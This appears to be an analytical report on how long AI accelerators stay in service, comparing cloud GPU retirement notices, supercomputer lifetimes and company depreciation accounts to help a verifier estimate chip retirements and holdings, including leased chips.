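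American regulators' interest in AI data centers has mainly been in how companies pay for them. Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in May 2026 that the financing of these projects had prompted many accounting questions to the agency's staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). York called for clear disclosure of how the parts of such a deal fit together, but did not address how long the chips last.

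Gillis (2026), a private citizen, asks the SEC in *Petition for Rulemaking Pursuant to SEC Rule 192* to make companies with large investments in AI hardware publish a table of it by the year it entered service. For each year and broad class of accelerator, the table would give the original cost, book value, remaining useful life, retirements and any accelerated depreciation. Companies would also report how much of each cohort was idle and how a one-year cut in useful life would affect profit. Gillis wrote the proposal for investors, but the table would also be an excellent supplement to a declaration for a verifier, because it would show what share of each cohort was still in service. The petition does not oblige the SEC to act. The proposed table also omits model numbers to protect trade secrets, so a verifier would still have to match the classes to the declared chips.

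Rental prices were the first real test of Burry's argument. H100s installed in 2023 turned three in 2026, the age by which he expected chips to have little economic value left, and their rents went up. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, concluded in November that rents for older chips had weakened the argument. The higher rents are evidence against a life of two to three years, at least for the H100. But DSHR's Blog had pointed out in February that old hardware was making money because buyers could not get enough new hardware. That shortage has continued for most of the year since, so nobody yet knows what a three-year-old accelerator earns when new ones are plentiful.

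Neither side has changed its position. In August 2026 Burry compared the AI buildout to the years before the 2008 crisis and said that "the shenanigans are apparent today" (Moadel, 2026, *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008*). He was still arguing about depreciation in November, when most of Wall Street was more concerned about Huang's departure from Nvidia, according to Duprey (2026, *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang*). Nadella told the DealBook Summit on November 18 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. At the end of that month, Rajgopal wrote that the fact that chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment is profitable. He thinks investors should also ask how much a company must spend to keep up with its rivals, an amount that can exceed its depreciation even when all its old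 chips still run.

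## Booked lives compared with observed retirements

Most of the chips in the depreciation dispute are still too new to settle it, but some older generations have already left the market. Cloud companies give notice before they stop renting out a type of chip, and Microsoft and Google have published such notices for several Nvidia GPUs they first offered between 2016 and 2018. At the time, the hyperscalers were depreciating servers over three or four years, which Cooper gives as the starting point for the later increases. The notices therefore allow a direct comparison between the life a company reported when it bought a chip and how long it rented that chip out.

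### The retirement notices

A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical server that works like a separate computer. Each type of virtual machine comes with a particular chip, and a retirement notice gives the date after which that type will no longer run.

| Chip and cloud | First offered | Retirement announced | End date | Length of notice | Years offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
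| K80, Azure | December 2016 | August 2021 | September 6, 2023 | 24 months (at first 12) | 6.8 |
| P100, Azure | December 2017 | August 2021 | September 6, 2023 | 24 months (at first 12) | 5.7 |
| P40, Azure | December 2017 | August 2021 | September 6, 2023 | 24 months (at first 12) | 5.7 |
| V100, Azure | March 2018 | March 2024 | September 30, 2025, but later in eight regions | 18 months | 7.6 |
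| K80, Google Cloud | February 2017 | May 2023 | May 1, 2024 | 12 months | 7.2 |
| P100, Google Cloud | September 2017 | September 2025 | September 15, 2026 | 12 months | 9.0 |
| P4, Google Cloud | – | August 2026 | August 1, 2027 | 12 months | – |
| T4, Google Cloud | – | August 2026 | August 1, 2027 | 12 months | – |

Microsoft opened the K80 machines on Azure, its cloud, to all customers on December 1, 2016. *ND and NCv2 virtual machines now available* (Microsoft, 2017) announced the P40 and P100 a year later, and *NCv3 VMs generally available, other GPUs expanding regions* (EricStarker, 2018) announced the V100. Google's announcement and end dates come from Google Cloud's list of the features it is withdrawing. Its start dates come from *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (AIwire, 2017) and are for public test versions. Counting from the K80's full release in September 2017 would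 shorten its time on Google Cloud from 7.2 years to 6.6.

Microsoft first planned to retire its K80, P100 and P40 machines on August 31, 2022, according to Gaynor (2021), *More Azure VMs Series Face Retirement in 2022 and 2024*. Five months before that date, it gave K80 customers another year to move their work (Microsoft, *NC-series Azure Virtual Machines retirement extended to 31 August 2023*, 2022). It extended the P100 and P40 dates by a year too, then postponed all three retirements by six more days, to September 6, 2023, the deadline in Microsoft's *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*.

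Microsoft's V100 machines also had no single retirement date. Microsoft (2024) gave 18 months' notice for three of the four machine types in the series. *Standard_NC24rs_v3 virtual machines will be retired on March 31st, 2025* (2024) set the fourth type's retirement six months earlier, but Microsoft later moved it to the same date as the others. Microsoft then kept the series running in eight regions for another five to nine months. For one of those regions, China North 3, the main documentation gives an end date of June 2026, but Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese cloud gives June 2027.

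All of these changes were postponements, and Microsoft said it made the 2022 extensions because customers had asked for more time. A verifier should therefore treat an announced end date as the earliest likely one. Google's list shows exactly twelve months between announcement and shutdown for all four of its GPUs.

Amazon's record is less complete. AWS began renting out K80s in September 2016 (AWS, 2016) and V100s in October 2017, according to AWSInsider's *With P3 Instances, AWS Pushes Bounds of GPU Computing* (2017). *Deprecation Notices*, from the software company Cloudera, tells customers to move off one type of V100 machine because AWS is phasing it out, but gives no date for the end of the service. The comparison below therefore covers only Microsoft and Google.

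### How far off the accounts were

The table shows how long each chip stayed on offer beyond four years and beyond six years, and how far its final end date was from the one first announced. Four years was the longest depreciation life the companies were using when they bought the first of these chips. Microsoft adopted a six-year life in July 2022, and Alphabet did so in 2023.

| Chip and cloud | Years offered | Beyond a four-year life | Beyond a six-year life | Beyond the first announced end date |
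|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100, Azure | 5.7 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| P40, Azure | 5.7 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| K80, Azure | 6.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| K80, Google Cloud | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| V100, Azure | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0 in most regions |
| P100, Google Cloud | 9.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Average, ignoring minus signs | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The clouds offered these chips for seven years on average. The accounts at the time of purchase used lives of three or four years, so anyone who relied on them would have expected retirement far too early. The six-year life comes much closer, within two years of the observed figure in every case except Google's P100.

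However, Microsoft's move to a six-year life came too late to affect the depreciation of the first of these chips. On a four-year life, a V100 server installed in March 2018 would have been fully depreciated in March 2022, four months before the change. Customers could go on renting it for three and a half years after it was fully depreciated.

Amazon also extended the booked life of its servers, from three years to four in January 2020 and to five in January 2022, according to theCUBE Research. For a V100 server installed in October 2017, the first change moved the expected retirement from October 2020 to October 2021. The second change came three months after the server was fully depreciated.

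This suggests that the companies lengthened their estimates at least partly because they saw that old machines were still earning money. Alphabet reports that it uses the past performance of its assets to set their lives. If so, published lives tend to follow how long owners have been keeping their machines, and may be slow to reflect a change to longer or shorter use. Amazon's cut to five years is an exception, since Amazon justified it by the pace of new technology.

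The sample has only six cases, and they aren't independent, because Microsoft retired three of the chips in one decision. Including another provider's chips would also change the averages.

### The same chip at two companies

The P100 best illustrates how much a chip's service life depends on its owner. Google began offering it less than three months before Microsoft did and kept it three years longer. An estimated useful life of 7.4 years, halfway between the two companies' actual service periods, would have been wrong by more than a year and a half for both.

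Providers also don't retire chips strictly in order of age. Microsoft removed the K80 and the P100 on the same day, although it had offered the K80 for a year longer. Google plans to drop the T4, a 2018 chip, in August 2027, but its retirement list doesn't include the older V100. Microsoft recommends the T4 to some customers who have to move off its V100s.

Microsoft attributes its first round of retirements to better chips and the need to keep its service reliable. Performance had typically more than doubled with each generation, so a customer could often do the same work more cheaply on fewer new machines. By then the K80s were popular with students and developers who wanted the lowest hourly price, and for applications that needed a GPU available but used it lightly. Defenders of the six-year life describe this same move to less demanding work, which kept the K80 in service on Azure for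 a little under seven years.

Nvidia's support schedule can also give a verifier early warning of a retirement. Google Cloud links the end of its K80 service to Nvidia's announcement in June 2022 that it would stop supporting the chip. That announcement came eleven months before Google gave its own notice and almost two years before it shut the service down. It would not have helped with Azure, because Microsoft had announced the K80's retirement ten months earlier.

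As with CUDA, losing support in the newest software doesn't force operators to retire a chip immediately. Nvidia withdrew V100 support from version 8 of its AI infrastructure software in May 2026, but its *End of Life Notices* confirm that the older 7.x line still supports the chip.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) concludes from the cloud retirements that none of these chips was retired because it had stopped working, and the failure records support that. But its examples are Google's P100, retired after nine years, Azure's V100, after eight, and the K80, after about seven on both clouds. Including Azure's P100 and P40, which lasted less than six years, makes the record less favorable to long lives.

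### What companies report about chips still running

Neither cloud's notices give a retirement date for the A100, the next generation to test. Microsoft says its V100 retirement does not affect A100 or H100 machines, and Google's retirement list includes neither chip. If Google keeps to its usual twelve months' notice, an A100 it rents out today should still be available in a year.

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said at the Cisco AI Summit in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server except after a failure, because customers still wanted them. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), an article that the investor site credits to an AI agent, quotes the exchange. Garman added that newer chips give up some numerical precision to run AI faster, which makes them unsuitable for certain scientific calculations. Some of AWS's A100s are therefore probably doing no AI work,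 although they would still belong on a declaration of AI chips.

Garman has an interest in this, since AWS rents out A100s and Amazon's profits depend partly on how long they last. His statement is still more useful than Nvidia's claim that old A100s are fully utilized, because it covers chips that were removed as well as those still in service. If it is accurate, the servers that Amazon retired ahead of schedule in late 2024 included no working A100s. Garman did not say how many A100s had failed.

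Like Nvidia's claim, Garman's came too early to confirm a six-year life, but just late enough to test a five-year one. At Amazon's re:Invent conference two months earlier, Garman had told reporters that the company depreciates "AI infrastructure" over five years because its life may be shorter, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*. His remark is the clearest public indication of which servers are in the "subset" that Amazon moved from six years to five, though it doesn't identify any models. If AWS installed its first A100s before the end of 2020, they had already been in service for more than five years by February 2026, and AWS had removed none by choice.

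Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, which Alpine Macro cited in 2025, had already outlasted Alphabet's six-year estimate by one or two years. Google uses TPUs for its own products and also rents them out, so it can find work for an old one even when no customer wants it. But it also now sells TPUs, and buyers will pay more for a chip they expect to last.

### Supercomputers as a comparison

Public supercomputers have clearer start and end dates than cloud products, because operators install and shut down each machine as a whole. Oak Ridge ran Titan for about seven years, from 2012 to August 2019, and Summit for about six, from 2018 to 2024. Both lifetimes are close to the cloud average.

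Summit used the same V100 chip that Azure offered for 7.6 years, but Oak Ridge, the public laboratory that ran Summit, stopped using V100s more than a year earlier than the commercial cloud did. Wear doesn't explain the difference. Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge ran 27,756 of the chips at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and that only 0.4% ever had a double-bit memory error, which the hardware can detect but not correct.

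The more likely explanation is how governments pay for such machines. Computing centers have received a new one roughly every five years, as Lockwood observed, and the new machine needs staff, electricity and often the same building. Scientists generally don't pay to use the machines, so an old one can't cover its costs with rent, as an old cloud GPU can. Its maintenance contract with the manufacturer also runs out, and renewing it for aging parts can be expensive. The shutdown date therefore depends heavily on a procurement plan made years earlier, and a cloud company short of GPUs has no reason to follow the same timetable.

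Titan also shows that the life of a machine can be a poor guide to the life of its chips. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan and ran for a total of about 100,000 GPU-years, an average of between three and four years each, or about half of Titan's lifetime. Titan is an extreme case because of its defective cards, but if a cloud provider replaces failed GPUs during a product's life, its average GPU will also have a shorter life than the product, though by a smaller margin.

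### From the end of a product to the removal of a chip

A retirement notice ends customers' access to a type of virtual machine. According to Microsoft's *Retired Azure VM size series*, retired types run on older hardware that the company no longer supports and will replace with newer generations. The document gives no date for the replacement and does not mention what happens to the old chips, which could go into storage, to a reseller, or to a team inside the company.

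A notice can also cover only some of a company's chips of a given model, so a verifier can't assume that all of them will be retired on the date it gives. The V100 retirement in September 2025 applied to only one Azure series, NCv3. Microsoft still recommends another series with V100s, NDv2, to customers leaving a different product that ends in 2027.

So some chips last longer than the products they belong to, while others serve for less time because the provider bought them after the launch. Suppose a company offers a chip for seven years, buys equal numbers of it throughout the first three and removes them all on the last day. The chips would serve for between four and seven years, with an average of five and a half, so the seven-year average in the table is consistent with a typical service life slightly under six years. The original estimates of three or four years would still have been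 one and a half to two and a half years too short, but the six-year life would be about right instead of a year too short.

Neither company publishes when it bought its GPUs, so the size of this correction is a guess. The V100 arrived on Azure only fifteen months after the K80, so purchases of the K80 were probably limited to its first two years or so. A chip that stays in demand for longer, as the H100 has, would be bought over a longer period, which would increase the difference between the product's life and the average chip's.

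Scale also limits the comparison, because companies bought the K80, P100 and V100 before the AI boom, in small numbers and at low prices by today's standards. The cost of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software rose by $83 billion in the year to June 2026. An owner loses little by leaving a few racks of K80s plugged in, since removing them would free very little power. The argument for early replacement is much stronger if H100s use a third of a company's electricity. But replacing that many chips takes years of purchases, and manufacturers may not be able to supply them. The old retirements can't show which effect will be larger.

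### Do the notices predict better than the accounts?

Retirement notices predict retirement dates more accurately than booked lives do, over the year or two that the notices cover. The first announced end date was wrong by half a year on average, compared with 1.2 years for the six-year life and three years for the four-year life. The notices have an advantage in this comparison because a company issues one after it has made its decision and needs to look only 12 to 18 months ahead, whereas it forecasts a useful life when the chip is new.

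A fairer test compares each retirement notice with what the accounts implied on the day it was issued. Microsoft announced the K80's retirement in August 2021, eight months after a four-year life implied the first K80s should have left service. It announced the V100's retirement on March 29, 2024, the same month that its six-year life implied the first V100s should have left, but they still had 18 months to go. In both cases the schedule for the oldest chips had already run out, so the notice was outsiders' only forward-looking evidence.

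The terms on which a provider sells a chip may indicate its plans before it publishes a retirement notice. Cloud companies offer discounts to customers who commit to renting for one or three years. Google has stopped selling three-year commitments for the P4, according to Google Cloud, and for the T4. Both chips have less than a year left. Microsoft stopped selling reservations for its NP series, which uses another kind of accelerator, in April 2026, nearly 14 months before the series is due to end. A provider that still sells three-year commitments on its A100s presumably expects to be running at least some of them in three years.

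However, notices and sales terms exist only for hardware that a company rents to the public. Meta doesn't rent out its chips, so it has no customers to warn. A developer that leases a whole data center will learn about hardware replacements from a private contract. Many of the largest training clusters fall into one of these two groups, and for them the published useful life may be the only estimate an outsider can get without asking the owner.

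## Estimating retirements from published accounts

Every publicly listed company that owns AI chips, whether or not it rents them out, publishes what its equipment cost and how much of that cost it has depreciated. Both totals change when the company adds or removes equipment, so an outsider can use them to estimate how old its equipment is and how much it removed during a year.

### Two equations and an average age

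The first equation follows the original cost of the equipment on the books:

closing cost = opening cost + additions − cost of equipment removed

The second does the same for accumulated depreciation, the total charged so far on that equipment:

closing accumulated depreciation = opening accumulated depreciation + the year's charge − accumulated depreciation on equipment removed

Suppose a company starts the year with servers that cost $100 billion, adds $40 billion and ends with $130 billion. It must have removed servers that cost $10 billion. Suppose also that its accumulated depreciation starts at $40 billion, increases by the year's charge of $20 billion and ends at $51 billion. The company must have removed $9 billion of accumulated depreciation along with those servers. They were therefore 90% depreciated, so on a six-year schedule they were about 5.4 years old on average. This figure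 would be very useful to a verifier because it estimates when the company actually retired its servers. It can't exceed six years, though, because a server removed after nine years is 100% depreciated, just like one removed after six.

The age of the remaining equipment follows from the same reasoning. A two-year-old server on a six-year schedule has lost two sixths of its cost, so across a whole fleet:

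average age ≈ useful life × accumulated depreciation ÷ original cost

In the example, that is 6 × 51 ÷ 130, or about 2.4 years. The average is weighted by cost, and it is too low if the company still has fully depreciated machines. With $10 billion of two-year-old servers and $10 billion of eight-year-old ones, the true average is five years, but the formula gives four.

### Alphabet's equipment in 2025

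Alphabet's property table, which edgar.tools (2026) reproduces, has enough figures to try both equations.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost, in service | 199.8 | 266.5 | 66.7 |
| Cost of assets not yet in service | 50.6 | 78.6 | 28.0 |
| Accumulated depreciation | 79.4 | 98.5 | 19.1 |

*Billions of dollars.*

The first equation gives an impossible result for Alphabet. The total cost of its property and equipment, including assets not yet in service, was $250.4 billion at the start of the year. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on property and equipment, which should have brought the total to $341.8 billion at most, but the closing total was $345.1 billion. The equation therefore implies that Alphabet removed minus $3.3 billion of equipment. The most likely explanation is that the $91.4 billion counts cash paid during the year, while Alphabet records equipment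 when it arrives, sometimes before paying for it.

The second equation works better because it doesn't depend on when Alphabet pays its bills. Alphabet charged $21.1 billion of depreciation in 2025, but its accumulated depreciation rose by only $19.1 billion, so it must have taken about $2.0 billion of accumulated depreciation off its books along with the equipment it removed. That equipment cost at least $2.0 billion when new, and more if some of it was not fully depreciated. Even if all of it was servers and network equipment, $2.0 billion is only about 2% of the servers and network equipment Alphabet had at the start of the year.

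This low rate of retirement fits the evidence that Google keeps old chips running, but exchange rates could easily distort such a small number. About a quarter of Alphabet's long-lived assets are outside the United States, according to edgar.tools' *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026). If a quarter of the opening accumulated depreciation was in foreign currencies and those currencies rose 5% against the dollar, that would have added about $1.0 billion to the closing figure, and the true amount removed would be $3.0 billion instead of $2.0 billion. The effect would be smaller if Alphabet's foreign subsidiaries keep their books in dollars.

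### The age of Meta's servers

Meta is better for estimating age because it reports the cost of its servers and network assets to the nearest million dollars. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment*, and the 2025 figures come from Meta.

| End of year | Servers and network assets | Increase during the year | Construction in progress | Most that could remain at the end of 2025, as a share of cost |
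|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20.5 | – | 11.3 | 21% |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 26% |
| 2022 | 34.3 | 8.7 | 25.1 | 35% |
| 2023 | 46.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 48% |
| 2024 | 68.4 | 21.6 | 26.8 | 70% |
| 2025 | 98.0 | 29.6 | 50.5 | – |

*Billions of dollars, except the last column.*

Each increase equals additions minus removals, and Meta does not publish the two figures separately. If it removed $3 billion of servers in 2025, it must have added about $32.6 billion.

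The last column does not depend on an estimate of removals. At the end of 2023, Meta had $46.8 billion of servers and network assets. Even if it still had all of them at the end of 2025, they would have made up only 48% of the total, so at least 52% had entered service in 2024 or 2025. By the same reasoning, no more than 21% of the total could have been over five years old at the end of 2025.

A verifier could use these limits to test a company's explanation for retiring equipment. At the end of 2026, Meta's only equipment more than five years old will be whatever remains of the $25.6 billion in place at the end of 2021. If Meta removed $40 billion of equipment from service in 2026 and said all of it was over five years old, that claim would be inconsistent with its own accounts.

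Estimating the average age of Meta's servers takes more guesswork, because Meta gives one figure for accumulated depreciation on all its property, $57.3 billion at the end of 2025. If all of that belonged to the servers, their average age would be 3.2 years, which is an upper limit because some of it belongs to buildings and other equipment. If those were 20% to 30% depreciated, the servers' share would be $33 billion to $41 billion, and their average age 1.8 to 2.3 years. The same assumptions for the end of 2024, with a five-year life, give 1.7 to 2.2 years.

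The estimated share of server cost that Meta had already depreciated fell during 2025. The calculated age of its servers rose slightly, but only because the 2025 calculation uses Meta's new 5.5-year useful life. When a company changes the useful life of its servers, the depreciated share is therefore a better measure for outsiders to compare from year to year than the calculated age.

Amazon is harder to analyze because its accumulated depreciation of $177.1 billion also covers warehouses and delivery equipment. That total is larger than the entire cost of its servers and networking equipment, so it sets no useful upper limit on their age.

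### Construction in progress and write-downs

Companies record equipment as construction in progress until they put it into service. Meta's construction in progress rose by $23.7 billion in 2025, nearly as much as its servers and network assets did. Part of that increase is unfinished buildings, but part may be accelerators waiting for power or network connections. When Meta puts them into service in 2026, they will appear as new servers, although Meta paid for some of them in 2025.

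The combined value of assets not yet in service at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon grew from $124 billion to $201 billion during 2025. A declaration should list an accelerator from the day it is delivered, so a verifier who estimated holdings only from equipment in service would leave out a large and growing stock.

Write-downs cause a different error. If a company writes $5 billion off servers that cost $100 billion and adds the amount to accumulated depreciation, the formula makes a fleet depreciated over six years look 0.3 years older, even though no server has aged or been retired. Accelerated depreciation has a similar effect for a while, because the company records the extra charge before it retires the machines.

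### A fleet whose purchases double

Rapid growth makes it very hard to infer a chip's life from a company's totals. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of accelerators in its first year, then $20 billion, $40 billion and $80 billion, spreading each year's purchases evenly over the year. At the end of the fourth year, the four cohorts are on average 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 years old. The average age of the fleet is:

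(10 × 3.5 + 20 × 2.5 + 40 × 1.5 + 80 × 0.5) ÷ 150 ≈ 1.2 years

The oldest cohort makes up less than 7% of the cost. Whatever happens to it, the total will barely move.

The next table gives the cost of the accelerators that retire each year if the company buys no more. In the last column, lives vary around an average of six years: 10% of each cohort lasts four years, 20% five, 40% six, 20% seven and 10% eight.

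| Year | All last four years | All last six years | Lives of four to eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 26 |
| 9 | 0 | 40 | 37 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 42 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

*Billions of dollars at original cost.*

By the end of year 8, the whole fleet has been retired if chips last four years, but only a fifth of it if they last six. The two assumptions lead to very different declarations only once the large cohorts are old enough to retire. In year 5, the declarations differ by $10 billion, for a fleet that cost $150 billion.

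A spread of lives is more realistic than a fixed six-year life, and it changes what a verifier should find suspicious. Retirements of $5 billion in years 5 and 6 and $28 billion of chips still running after year 10 are both normal for this fleet, though they would surprise a verifier who assumed the fixed life. The spread also cuts the largest year of retirements from $80 billion to $42 billion, so the sudden removal of a whole cohort would stand out more.

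If the company keeps buying, the retirements are even harder to see. When purchases multiply by *g* every year and every chip lasts *L* years, the chips retiring in a given year are those bought *L* years before, so:

retirements ÷ purchases in the same year = 1 ÷ *g*^*L*

When purchases double every year, annual retirements equal 6.3% of that year's purchases if chips last four years and 1.6% if they last six. The size of the fleet is hardly a better guide to how long chips last. At the end of a year, the chips in the fleet have cost a total of 1.88 times that year's purchases if they last four years and 1.97 times if they last six, a difference of 5%.

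Actual spending has been growing almost this fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026) and plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026 (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, 2026). Plans also rose during the year. In February, Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion (*Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings*, 2026), and by October its upper figure was $205 billion. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, were $66.1 billion higher in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, a rise the company attributes mainly to AI (Amazon, 2026).

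These totals include buildings, so they only roughly indicate how fast accelerator purchases are growing. If accelerator purchases grew steadily at the same rate, by a factor of 1.8 a year, retirements would equal about 10% of a year's purchases with a four-year life and 3% with a six-year life. Changes in how quickly a company installs its equipment could easily hide this difference of 7 percentage points. In 2025, Alphabet's assets not yet in service grew by an amount equal to 31% of its purchases.

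The accounts should become more informative when the large recent cohorts reach retirement age. At least half of Meta's servers and network assets, by cost, entered service in 2024 and 2025 and will be 5.5 years old between mid-2029 and mid-2031. If Meta replaces them after four years instead, removals should start rising sharply in 2028. Until then, it will be hard to tell from Meta's accounts which of these lifespans is right.

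### From dollars to chips

Even a perfect estimate of the cost of retired equipment would not show how many accelerators were retired, because the companies count accelerators together with ordinary servers and network switches. The roughly $2.0 billion of equipment that Alphabet removed from its books in 2025 could have been entirely old TPUs or included none.

Alphabet's rounding also makes retirements harder to estimate. The company reports that servers and network equipment made up approximately 60% of its technical infrastructure at the end of both 2024 and 2025, which implies that this equipment grew by about $37 billion during 2025. If "approximately 60%" means anything from 57.5% to 62.5%, the increase could have been between $28 billion and $46 billion, a range many times larger than the removals a verifier is looking for.

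A second 60% figure from Alphabet is easy to confuse with this one. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that about 60% of its investment had gone to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. The annual report instead groups networking equipment with servers. If her figure applies to all of 2025, Alphabet spent about $55 billion on servers alone. That is well above the $37 billion increase in servers and network equipment, probably because many of the new machines were not yet in service.

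Prices also differ between generations. Suppose the chips in the doubling fleet cost $20,000 each in the first year, then $30,000, $40,000 and $60,000. The company has then bought 3.5 million chips, and the 500,000 from the first year are 14% of the total, twice their share of the cost. If the verifier converted the first $10 billion of retirements into chips at the latest price, it would expect about 170,000 chips to be removed from the declaration instead of 500,000.

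Companies can record different costs for the same chip. When Alphabet keeps a TPU, it records roughly what the chip cost to make. A company that buys one records the price it paid, which includes the sellers' profit. A billion dollars of TPUs therefore represents more chips on Alphabet's books than on a buyer's.

The accounts also don't show where the equipment is. Alphabet reports $195.3 billion of long-lived assets in the United States and $66.5 billion elsewhere, and both figures include buildings and leased property. Neither figure would change if equipment moved from Virginia to Oregon or from Finland to Singapore, though an international verifier would need to know about the second move. The accounts don't list model or serial numbers.

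### Chips on another company's books

All of these estimates start from equipment on a company's own books, but a growing share of accelerators belongs to someone other than the user. An American company that leases specific equipment for more than a year must record a finance lease much as if it had bought the equipment, and an operating lease as a separate right to use it. If the company only buys computing time and the seller chooses the machines, the company generally records no equipment.

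Amazon includes finance-leased assets in its property accounts. These had cost $55.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to its note on *Leases*, and Amazon had already depreciated $40.4 billion (73%) of that. The company leases servers and networking equipment as well as buildings and aircraft, but doesn't say how much of the $55.6 billion is servers. The leased assets are far more depreciated than Amazon's property as a whole, so including them could make its equipment look noticeably older.

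Meta increasingly relies on other companies' capacity too. At the end of March 2026 it had $237.67 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for cloud capacity from outside suppliers and for its own servers, data centers and consumer hardware, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). It also had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, for data centers and some network infrastructure. If Meta moves work from its own accelerators to rented ones, its accounts could suggest that its computing power is shrinking when it is growing. Alphabet, which owns one of the largest fleets, reports under *Risk Factors* that it is entering "significant leasing arrangements with third party operators".

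Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an extreme case. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for a planned stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its expense for computing and infrastructure over the same six months was $8.9 billion. Even if all of the $482 million had gone on accelerators at $60,000 each, it would have bought only about 8,000. By the end of June the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months before.

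Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes where some of Anthropic's chips will appear instead. Investors have committed $34.5 billion of debt to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle, meaning a company that exists only for this deal. It is buying more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems in about 16 stages and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. By the earlier power calculation, a gigawatt could run about 770,000 B200s. Other companies, set up by developers such as TeraWulf, own the data centers, which Fluidstack rents on Anthropic's behalf.

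A verifier might therefore check the published accounts of Google, which designed these TPUs, Anthropic, which uses them, and TeraWulf, which built one of the sites, and not find the chips among any of those companies' purchases. Special purpose vehicles generally don't have to file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission unless they have sold securities to the public. Once the lease begins, the equipment may appear on Anthropic's balance sheet, but the amount would be based on future rent, which depends on interest rates as well as the price of the chips.

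Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund another new company to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic in a $63 billion deal, with deliveries from 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Epoch AI reports that the backers of AI XPV Platform want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028.

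Leased chips sometimes appear in the user's accounts. *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which has merged with the AI developer xAI, recorded a lease of chips and other equipment from the investment firm Valor as $4.5 billion of debt on its own balance sheet. But an outsider who adds up the owner's and user's balance sheets will count a chip under an operating lease twice, because the owner keeps it among its property while the user records a right to use it.

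Another company may keep using a chip after its lease ends, as with Microsoft's leased servers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent on one group of Anthropic's five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest, so this could affect many chips. Leased chips could also change hands early. If Anthropic defaults on its payments to AI XPV Platform, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

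Some of the computing capacity Anthropic uses could pass to other users even faster. Forlini reports agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for Anthropic to use Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. If Anthropic ended the agreements, it would stop using the chips, but SpaceX would have no reason to retire them.

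### Matching the two sides of a contract

An outsider could try to fill these gaps by comparing the accounts of a chip's user with those of its supplier. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) made this comparison for Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Of the eighteen relationships it found, only four were named in both Anthropic's prospectus and the other company's 2026 filings. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai without naming it in the prospectus, although Akamai names Anthropic. SpaceX's quarterly report refers to a "Customer B".

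A supplier's size explains much of what it discloses about its customers. Akamai's contract is worth about 39% of its revenue each year, so its investors need to know about it. Google's contract with Anthropic is worth much more but comes to only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet describes the customer as "a private company". This is a problem for verifiers, because the largest owners of accelerators have the least need to disclose who uses them.

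The contracts are more specific than the accounts. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its S-1, including a chip lease. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts were blacked out, including the price of each pod of chips. American rules allow a company to redact terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. An outsider who knew the price per pod could have divided the total rent by it to estimate how many pods Anthropic was leasing.

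Anthropic's total commitments are a poor basis for estimating retirements, because they cover electricity and buildings as well as chips, and much of the hardware does not exist yet. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the commitments had reached about $895.4 billion by the time the company amended its S-1 on November 2, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Some of the payments are up to 20 years away. Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or can still be canceled.

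### Private companies, governments and China

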